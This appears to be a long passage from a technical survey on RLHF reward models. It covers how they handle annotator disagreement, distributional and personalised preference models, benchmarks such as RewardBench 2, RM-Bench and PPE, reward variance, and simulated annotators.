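The pattern of ratings supports this conclusion. If annotators shared one opinion and made small random errors, their ratings would cluster around a single value. But Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, found that 24% of HelpSteer2 responses received both low and high helpfulness ratings. Agreement also depends on what annotators are judging. MultiPref's annotators fully agreed on 87% of judgements about harmlessness.

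But some of the variation comes from individuals rating inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in PRISM where one annotator rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. One annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The study attributes about a third of the inconsistent cases to opinions people form on the spot, and only one case to an unstable but genuine preference. It doesn't show how common inconsistency is, because it selected cases that were already inconsistent. Most datasets can't show that either, because they rarely include repeated ratings from the same person.

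### What a single score does with a split

Suppose five annotators compare the accounts of the sky, and three choose the plain one. If the dataset keeps all five labels, the best-fitting score gap is the log of the odds, log(3/2), or 0.41. If it keeps only the majority's choice, a larger gap always fits better, even beyond a gap of 5, which already predicts that 99% of people prefer the plain account. In practice, other pairs and the end of training limit the gap, but the label no longer shows that two people disagreed.

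Even an accurate reward gap can produce a policy that almost always gives the same account. If the policy starts by giving each account half the time, a gap of 0.41 raises the plain account's share to 60% when the KL penalty β is 1. When β is 0.1, the share rises to 98%, so the 40% who prefer the technical account see it only 2% of the time.

Training a reward model on every label was also not enough to make its scores reflect disagreement between annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained some 8-billion-parameter models on majority labels and others on every label, then tested them on new pairs. With both methods, the score gaps on divided pairs were similar to those on pairs where people agreed. One likely reason is that divided pairs often differ in conspicuous ways, such as length and formatting, that predict people's choices in other pairs. AI judges also failed to distinguish divided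 pairs from the rest. One declared a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's divided pairs and 73.1% of those with strong agreement.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what a single score represents when people disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or whether the annotator was told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

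The reason follows from the fitting condition. At the best fit, the model's predicted wins for each response a must equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b} P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sum_{b} \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

The left side is proportional to the Borda count. The right side increases with r_a, so a response with a higher count must have a higher score.

Borda count can rank another response above one that a majority prefers to every alternative. Suppose we add a third, mixed account of the sky, which is mostly plain but includes one formula. 60% of annotators are children who rank the accounts plain, mixed, technical, and 40% are students who rank them mixed, technical, plain. The plain account beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The mixed account beats the plain one 40% of the time and the technical one always, so its average is 70%, the highest of the three.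 Many people would consider this a good compromise. But the result depends on which responses are available, because without the technical account the plain one would win.

It also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the children claim to prefer the technical account to the mixed one, the mixed account's average falls to 40% and the plain one wins.

Comparisons also don't record how much is at stake for each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information has a benefit of −1 for each of the 80% who don't need it and 20 for each of the other 20%. The average benefit is 3.2, but the response containing the information loses 80% of comparisons, so the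 chatbot learns to leave it out.

Scores learned from pooled comparisons still rank responses by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each response independently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. Collecting more comparisons therefore wouldn't solve the Pell Grant problem, but asking students how much the information helps them might.

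### Predicting a range of opinions

A distributional reward model predicts how opinions about a response are spread out, as well as their average. In the simplest version of Siththaranjan and colleagues, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people prefer the first response. If both are 2, it predicts 64%.

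Zhang, Wang and colleagues improved this model by training it on the strength of each preference. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. They also accounted for each annotator's tendency to judge similar responses alike. The table shows how often each model predicted annotators' choices and how well it detected pairs that strongly divided them. The detection score is the chance that the model ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random pair with high agreement, so guessing gives 0.5.

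| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Original mean and spread | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Improved mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each rating | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

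The improved model detects some divided pairs without losing accuracy, but its detection score of about 0.6 is too low to identify them reliably. The model would be more useful for choosing which pairs to send to additional annotators.

A predicted spread can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25% of the jailbreaks. For one distributional model, the rate was 32% when responses were scored by their average, but 13% when they were scored by a pessimistic estimate, the value that 99% of a response's predicted scores exceed. With the pessimistic estimate, accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with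 68% for the ordinary model.

A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't represent the scores of a response that half of readers love and half hate. Wang, He and colleagues replaced the scoring head with a small diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a sample score. Repeated samples can form several clusters, and did so for 63% of responses that people rated both high and low, but also for 38% of those on which people nearly agreed. The language model underneath stays frozen, so training takes little compute.

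### Learning one person's preferences

A distribution shows that people disagree but not who holds which opinion. *PEBS* (2026) argues that a pooled reward model fits an average annotator who matches no actual person. Training a separate model for each annotator would avoid this, but few people make enough comparisons to train one. Partial pooling starts from the group's average and moves towards an individual's choices as that person makes more comparisons. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling annotator disagreement, reports that the most successful models use partial pooling.

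Movva and colleagues applied this to one feature at a time in Community Alignment. Annotators differed most in whether they preferred lists or paragraphs. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting only the weight on this feature for each person, using 16 of their conversations, improved a standard measure of prediction by 1.1 percentage points. The gain is small, but a developer can see what changed, and can personalise layout without adapting responses to each user's politics.

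Wojtowicz and colleagues used a language model to suggest ten dimensions on which the options differ, such as emotional depth for films, then estimated each person's preferences along those dimensions from only 20 choices. Their program predicted held-out choices 7 to 8 percentage points more accurately than a model using ten random dimensions. Some participants could also correct the program's inferred reasons for their choices, which added another 2 to 5 points for moral dilemmas. For films, one form of correction did not improve accuracy, but people still preferred the resulting description of their tastes. People's approval of a personal profile is therefore weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

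Personalised language models remain weak, and making them larger doesn't reliably help. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of user-specific preferences, a reward model with 7 billion parameters beat a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three subject areas. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that small trained reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses, similar to stronger AI judges. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that annotator-specific models are most accurate for people whose opinions are popular, and that having more labels from a person did not significantly improve the predictions. These methods may therefore help least the people with unpopular opinions, who are also served worst by pooling everyone's labels.

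### Varied preferences need varied responses

No method can learn a preference that the available responses never let people express. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are grieving. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the available replies are secular, the comparisons can't distinguish the two groups, however many people take part.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether this happens in practice. They surveyed representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totalling 15,000 people. Participants picked their favourite replies to everyday prompts from sets that included contrasting values, such as secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). Preferences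 varied widely within every country. But 21 language models answering the same prompts in English almost always favoured secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of participants' preferences.

Developers usually generate the responses for comparison by sampling a model several times with some randomness. This varies the wording more than the values. Only 15% of sets of four included a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

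They then tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn. They took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge consistently choose the response closer to a given value. With ordinary samples, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the original model only slightly more often than chance. With negatively correlated samples from one model, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same AI judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment shows that the preference became learnable but doesn't show whether real users would be more satisfied. The experiment used models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and a small laboratory could repeat the 8-billion-parameter version without hiring annotators.

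The Community Alignment dataset uses this sampling method for the first turn of each conversation. About 3,600 people, paid between $28 and $90 an hour, chose among four responses and often explained their choices. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers measure disagreement directly. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to try fitting a model to that person's preferences. Movva and colleagues found that the dataset's responses differ in substance, such as whether they offer practical steps or advice on mindset. PRISM gave annotators the same instructions, but its responses differ more in tone and in whether the model engages with the question.

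### One reward or several?

The practical case for a single pooled reward is strong. It needs only a few comparisons from each person, and averaging removes some of the noise from tired or inattentive annotators. A model also needs default behavior for users it has no information about, which a pooled reward can supply. On questions of harm, where MultiPref's annotators mostly agreed, a shared standard prevents users from training away a refusal that protects other people.

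The case against pooling annotators' preferences is strongest when people want different things for good reasons. A chatbot can give a child and a physics student each the explanation they want. Pooling instead gives both the majority's choice or a compromise, and it can badly fail a minority with much more at stake, as with the Pell Grant. The practical advantages of pooling don't remove this problem.

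The evidence supports personalising length, format and technical depth, which cause much of the disagreement and carry little risk, while keeping a common standard for safety. This doesn't settle contested moral and political questions, where a common answer overrides some people's values and a personalised one may only repeat a user's opinions back to them. With either approach, the dataset should keep every label and an anonymous identifier for each annotator. Researchers can then pool the labels later without losing the individual judgements, which they couldn't recover from a majority vote.

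## How can a reward model be tested before it is used?

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy on preference pairs held out from training. The model scores both responses in each pair, and it is correct if the preferred response scores higher.

Disagreement between annotators limits how high this accuracy can go. Wang, He and colleagues give an agreement rate of about 63% for HH-RLHF. If the same share p of people would choose the more popular response in every pair, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 63% when p is about 75%. A perfect reward model always picks the more popular response, so it would match about 75% of individual labels. But if annotators are unanimous on 26% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, two people still agree 63% of the time, and the best possible accuracy is also 63%. Without several labels per pair, a researcher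 can't tell which limit applies, or how much a model with 62% accuracy could improve.

### Calibration and spread

Accuracy also ignores the size of the score gaps. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators choose the plain account of the sky over the other response. One reward model scores the plain account 1 point higher, which predicts a 73% preference, and another scores it 3 points higher, which predicts 95%. Both models match 73% of the labels, but only the first is calibrated. A calibrated model's predicted percentages match how often people choose each response.

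The Brier score measures this difference as the average squared distance between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the annotator chose the plain account and 0 otherwise. The first model's Brier score is 0.197 and the second's is 0.247. Always predicting 50% would give 0.25, only slightly worse than the overconfident model. Dividing every score by a constant, fitted on held-out pairs, often corrects the overconfidence. This doesn't change the model's accuracy or the response that best-of-n sampling selects, but it does affect reinforcement learning, where halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL penalty β.

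The spread of scores across one policy's responses also matters, because a reward model can separate good text from gibberish by a wide margin and still give nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write.

### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

In March 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched *RewardBench*, the first public benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response, and many pairs have a subtle but verifiable reason for the choice, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected response. Guessing which response was chosen would score 50% on average. A year later, even a reward model with 3 billion parameters scored 90.9%, which left little room to tell good models apart.

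*RewardBench 2* (2025) is harder. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. The last column of the table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which had the highest average in the paper.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must recognise | Top model |
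|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | The response that answers the question asked, not a similar one | 98.4 |
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Safety | 450 | The response that complies or refuses appropriately | 96.7 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct solution | 77.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The response that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
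| Ties | 102 | Every correct answer to a question that has several | 81.2 |

Each domain needs its own way of producing wrong responses. For factuality, some came from models told to make subtle mistakes. Two AI judges checked the responses, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the judges disagreed. For precise instructions, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model, so that the one that follows the rule isn't also better written. The full benchmark uses responses from 20 models because reward models slightly favoured responses from their own base model.

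The Ties domain tests whether a reward model gives equally good answers similar scores. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores all seven above every wrong answer, and if the gap between the lowest correct score and the highest wrong score is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct scores. Suppose red scores 5, green scores 2, the other colors fall in between, and the best wrong answer scores 1. The order is right, but red and green are 3 points apart, while green is only 1 point above a wrong answer. A policy trained on these scores would learn to say "red" every time.

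Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks also correlate less strongly for existing public models than for models the researchers trained themselves, which suggests that some developers tuned their models to the older benchmark.

The final score is an unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. Some domains have so few prompts that a typical 8-billion-parameter model's average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

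The reward models trained for the paper also show why separate domain scores are useful. Training on the Skywork preference data helped most with focus and safety, while the Tülu 3 data helped with factuality. With Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct as the base model, the average score was 64.5 with Skywork alone, 63.7 with Tülu 3 alone, and 73.3 with both. Mathematics scores depended more on the base model. Reward models built on this 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored up to 71.6 in mathematics, compared with 69.9 for one built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

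### Testing for style and for real votes

A benchmark can be too easy if a strong model wrote the chosen responses and a weak one wrote the rejected responses, because the reward model only has to recognise the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore used GPT-4o to write both, except for harmful responses, which came from an uncensored model. One correct response explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes it wrong, but one reward model scored the two versions 4.48 and 4.47. It scored a longer version of the wrong response 4.66.

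RM-Bench has three versions of each response: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. Hard accuracy covers the three in which the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted. The best model in 2024 had an average accuracy of 70.1%, but its hard accuracy was 46.6%, worse than guessing. In mathematics, its hard accuracy was 28.4%.

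RM-Bench's results for DPO policies used as reward models also differ from those of earlier studies. With each of four training datasets, the DPO policy's implicit reward was 2 to 5 points more accurate than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Which design generalises better may therefore depend on the test.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena. The best AI judges agreed with about 69% of these votes, and the best reward model agreed with 67%. The second part has 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check, and 32 responses to each prompt from a single model. These responses contain natural mistakes of the kind a reward model would meet during training, whereas RewardBench 2 often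 uses mistakes made on request. Researchers can also use the 32 responses to measure how well a reward model chooses in best-of-n sampling as n, the number of candidates, grows. On coding problems, many reward models began to select worse responses as n grew.

### Top scores in 2026

*Skill-RM* (June 2026) compared recent models on several of these tests. The highest RewardBench 2 score was 85.0, from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that judges responses using a packaged set of evaluation instructions. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 84.1 on that test. It also had the highest RM-Bench score, 92.8, which is over 20 points above the best result of 2024. Models outside this comparison may have scored higher on either test.

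Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *R-Align* (2026) lists a RewardBench 2 score of 87.9 for Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model used as a judge. But the paper describes its tests as pairwise, and choosing the better of two responses is easier than finding the best of four.

### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

How to test a reward model depends on how the researcher will use it. RewardBench 2 first tested best-of-n sampling by having 113 reward models each select one of 16 generated responses to every prompt from seven standard tests. Average scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark and on the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87. The responses came from a fairly weak policy. Stronger policies got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference.

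The researchers then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each time from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The table shows some of the results. The two right-hand columns show averages over different sets of tests, so their scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Tülu 3, highest benchmark score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
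| From Tülu 3, best PPO result | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| From Tülu 3, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| From Tülu 3, trained only on Skywork data | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| From Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, so choosing the one with the highest benchmark score brought no benefit. The policy had scored 54.1 before PPO. A very low benchmark score, however, did predict a bad result.

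The reward model trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, yet it barely improved the policy, Tülu 3. Two other reward models trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct did only slightly better. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the Llama 3.1 base model, so even a difference in later training was enough to limit the improvement. The researchers recommend applying a successful reward model's training recipe to one's own policy instead of downloading the finished reward model. The evidence comes from only a few runs on one policy, but the same pattern appeared with RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE.

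Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to label responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then trained one copy of that model on each set of labels with DPO. They collected 12,190 votes from real users on the trained policies. The best policy had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model, so it would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters).

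Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies when used for training. This is consistent with the high correlation for best-of-n sampling, because Frick and colleagues picked models that already had high RewardBench scores, and a test that separates bad models from good ones can still fail to rank the good ones.

Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.80 when it was based on each reward model's weaker categories instead of its average. A policy can exploit a weakness in any category, so the worst scores may matter most. But PPE had an advantage, because its test votes and the votes on the trained policies came from the same website. Another measure, how well a reward model's choices reproduced the overall ranking of 20 chatbots, had almost no correlation with the outcome. Errors on single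 pairs average out in a ranking, as in Jha's comparison of crowdworkers and experts.

The other evidence is mixed. Liu, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results after PPO, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but they tested only four reward models and the result was not statistically significant. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score does not necessarily mean a better policy. In *R-Align*, two AI judges with similar benchmark scores each supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other collapsed.

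### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why an accurate reward model may not be useful. If a policy's likely responses all get nearly the same reward, their advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean across the policy's own responses to a prompt.

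Suppose a policy gives four accounts of the sky, each 25% of the time, and two reward models score each one from 0 to 1.

| Account | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| Good | 0.92 | 0.1 |
| Fair | 0.91 | 0.2 |
| Poor | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Reward variance | 0.000125 | 0.125 |
| Chance of the excellent account after one update | 25.1% | 28.9% |

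The update adds each account's probability times its advantage to the log of its weight, with a learning rate of 1 and no KL penalty. Reward model A ranks everything correctly, but most of its score range covers gibberish that this policy never writes. Reward model B gets half the pairs wrong but improves the policy about 40 times faster, because it scores the best account well above the rest. If B had given its top score to the poor account, it would have made the policy worse just as quickly.

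Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1 over the cube root of the variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. Multiplying A's scores by 30, or raising the learning rate, would solve the problem in this small example, but a researcher has to measure the variance to know that.

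Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This helps explain why benchmarks predict best-of-n results better than PPO results.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing reward model as the gold model, which stands in for true human judgement. They trained five other reward models on its labels and made a sixth by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. The sixth model was therefore perfectly accurate, but it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation,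 0.94. The sixth model, which was built to show that an accurate reward model can improve a policy slowly, strongly affects these correlations. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where an inaccurate reward model may eventually lower the gold reward.

The experiment also shows why the source of the test pairs matters. The reward model trained only on the policy's own responses correctly ranked 66% of new pairs from that policy and 63% of pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback correctly ranked 59% and 76% respectively, and had half the reward variance. A benchmark made of other models' responses would give the second model a higher score, even though it was worse for training this policy.

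Some errors can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a policy that often gives a mediocre response and rarely gives an excellent one. With accurate rewards, the policy first learns to favour the mediocre response and can keep doing so for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a very low score, the policy moves directly towards the excellent one.

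They used this idea to adjust the accuracy measure. In the adjusted measure, an error doesn't count if the rejected responses all score below the policy's average reward, because training wouldn't make them more likely. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the adjusted measure usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did. Its correlation with those results was still below 0.4, and sometimes negative.

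### What to measure on a small budget

Running RewardBench 2 on an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 8 minutes on one data-centre processor, while each PPO run in the RewardBench 2 paper took 768 processor-hours. A benchmark is therefore a sensible first filter for bad reward models, if the researcher checks the weakest domains as well as the average. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) tested 54 small reward models, built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. It trained each version with three random seeds, which helps separate real differences from luck.

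The researcher should next estimate the reward variance on responses from the policy that the reward model will train. This needs no labels, and 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts are enough. To compare reward models fairly, the researcher should first put their scores on a common scale, using one fixed set of varied responses.

Measuring a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses requires labels. With 500 labeled pairs and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so this test can reveal a large weakness but can't rank two similar models. Having several people judge some of the same pairs gives an estimate of the highest accuracy a reward model could reach.

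If no annotators are available, school mathematics problems can replace some of their work, because a program can check the answers. For each problem, the researcher selects the response that the reward model scores highest from sets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then plots how often the selected response is correct at each set size. A curve that rises and then falls means that some wrong answers get very high scores, and reinforcement learning would probably train the policy to produce them. A reward model that passes these tests still needs a short training run with a small policy, whose responses are scored by something other than the reward model.

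## How can experiments be run without many annotators or large models?

Researchers training a small policy need an independent measure of success, and human judgement is expensive. In a video game, they can use the score for free. They can train the policy on comparisons alone, without showing it the score, and then count the points it earns.

### Small control tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested learning from human comparisons on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and usually chose within five seconds. Each robot task used 700 comparisons and each game used 5,500. The researchers also trained policies on comparisons from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and on the true reward itself. The difference between those two results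 shows how much performance was lost by learning from comparisons, and the difference between the results from the program's comparisons and the contractors' shows how much human judgement hurt or helped.

On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to training on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as one from the program. In two cases, human comparisons worked better than the program's. A four-legged robot learned more from them, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which it stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, random exploration rarely leads to overtaking, but people rewarded any progress towards it. In Q*bert, however, the policy trained on human comparisons never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

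The known reward also helped the researchers find failures. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies never ended. The environment can also leak information. If an episode ends when a robot falls over, the policy can learn from the ending that falling matters, so the researchers removed such endings.

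One game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. The experiments are weak on repetition, because each result from human feedback comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the robots.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of task to study disagreement. It starts from recorded robot behaviour and a fixed set of 2,000 comparisons by up to 100 crowd annotators. Its reward model contains four "experts", which score a clip in different ways, and a small network that sets each expert's weight. With one expert, the model is identical to an earlier design, so any difference between the two comes from the extra experts. Averaged over six walking and running datasets, the policy's score rose from 77.4 with one expert to 84.3 with four. The advantage nearly vanished when all the labels came from ten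 annotators, which supports the idea that the experts capture disagreement. When the researchers reversed a further 30% of the labels, the four-expert version kept 88% of its score, compared with 74% for the one-expert version.

Training these reward models takes one graphics processor, but the gain on robot-arm tasks was only 1.2 points, well within the variation between runs. The paper explains why using one expert works best in a medium-sized maze, although its own table shows a higher score with four experts (65.1 versus 60.4). Its explanations of results on individual tasks therefore deserve some caution.

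A true reward makes error measurable, but it is a formula written by a designer, and people may disagree with it. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), volunteers could see each clip's total reward to help with close calls. On some pairs, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total, because movement that scores well can look clumsy. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares scripted and human annotators on seven datasets. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels, but on one walking task it fell from 108.1 to 90.8. The human labels in such studies often come from the researchers themselves. For *LEMUR* (2026), two researchers each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour, which the paper presents as a proof of concept.

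### Simulated annotators with deliberate flaws

A program that always picks the higher total is more reliable than any person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, gave such a program human-like flaws. It prefers clip 1 to clip 0 with probability

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 0) = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^{1} - \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^{0}\Big]\Big)$$

where H is the number of steps in a clip, β sets how reliable the program is, and γ sets how much it discounts earlier steps. (This β is separate from the KL penalty.) An infinite β always picks the higher total, and a β of 0 is a coin toss. Lee and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so that they could trace any loss of performance to a single flaw.

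| Flaw | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Random choice | Uses β = 1, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistakes | Finds the higher total, then reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when both clips earn too little |
| Ties | Calls two clips equal when their totals are close |
| Short-sightedness | Uses γ = 0.9, so the last step counts most |

Suppose one clip earns 1 point ten steps before its end, and another earns half a point on its last step. The short-sighted program values the first at 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the second at 0.5, so it picks the second even though that clip earned half as many points.

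Random choice and mistakes affect a reward model differently, even when their overall error rates look alike. The Bradley–Terry model describes random choice exactly, but it predicts almost no errors on obvious pairs, and the program that makes mistakes gets 10% of those wrong too. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming people answer at random 10% of the time.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each on one consumer graphics card. Both algorithms did fairly well when every answer was correct, even if the program skipped some pairs or declared ties. On a four-legged robot, letting the program skip pairs or declare ties worked better than making it choose every time. Both often did badly when the program made mistakes or chose at random. At least in these tasks, wrong labels did more harm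 than missing ones, which is a reason to let annotators decline to answer.

The labels cost nothing. Researchers still use the design, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the same flaws to yes-or-no judgements of single clips. But real people combine several flaws, and researchers have to invent the error rates and thresholds. The program also compares summed rewards, which people may not do. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge by summed reward, the rewards learned from their choices still performed comparatively poorly.

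### Language models as simulated annotators

Text such as an explanation of the sky has no built-in score for a simulated annotator to copy, so the annotator has to judge the text itself. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's language models to build 13 annotators that differed in model, prompt and worked examples, then reversed 25% of the choices at random. A thousand comparisons cost $6, compared with $300 for crowdworkers.

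The noise was meant to make the annotators more realistic. A single GPT-4 prompt already agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), but it was too consistent. The chance that one judgement differed from the majority of three others was 10% for the GPT-4 prompt, 35% for people and 43% for the noisy pool. This consistency changed the results. With comparisons from people or the noisy pool, heavy optimisation eventually made the policy worse. With the GPT-4 prompt it never did, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO, which contradicts the human results. Randomly reversing labels seemed to be enough to reproduce the decline, though it was strongest with the whole pool.

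To validate the simulation, Dubois and colleagues repeated the experiments with human annotators. In each column of the table, the same kind of annotator, human or simulated, supplied any training comparisons and judged the final model. The figures are win rates against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Method, starting from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
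| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Training on best-of-n responses | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further fine-tuning on chosen responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98 when they included existing models such as GPT-4, and 0.94 for only the methods the researchers trained. With six methods, 0.94 means one neighbouring pair swapped places, so the agreement is good but rests on few comparisons. The simulation is less reliable for the sizes of the effects. For example, further fine-tuning on chosen responses looks harmless in the simulation, but it lowered the human win rate by more than 6 points.

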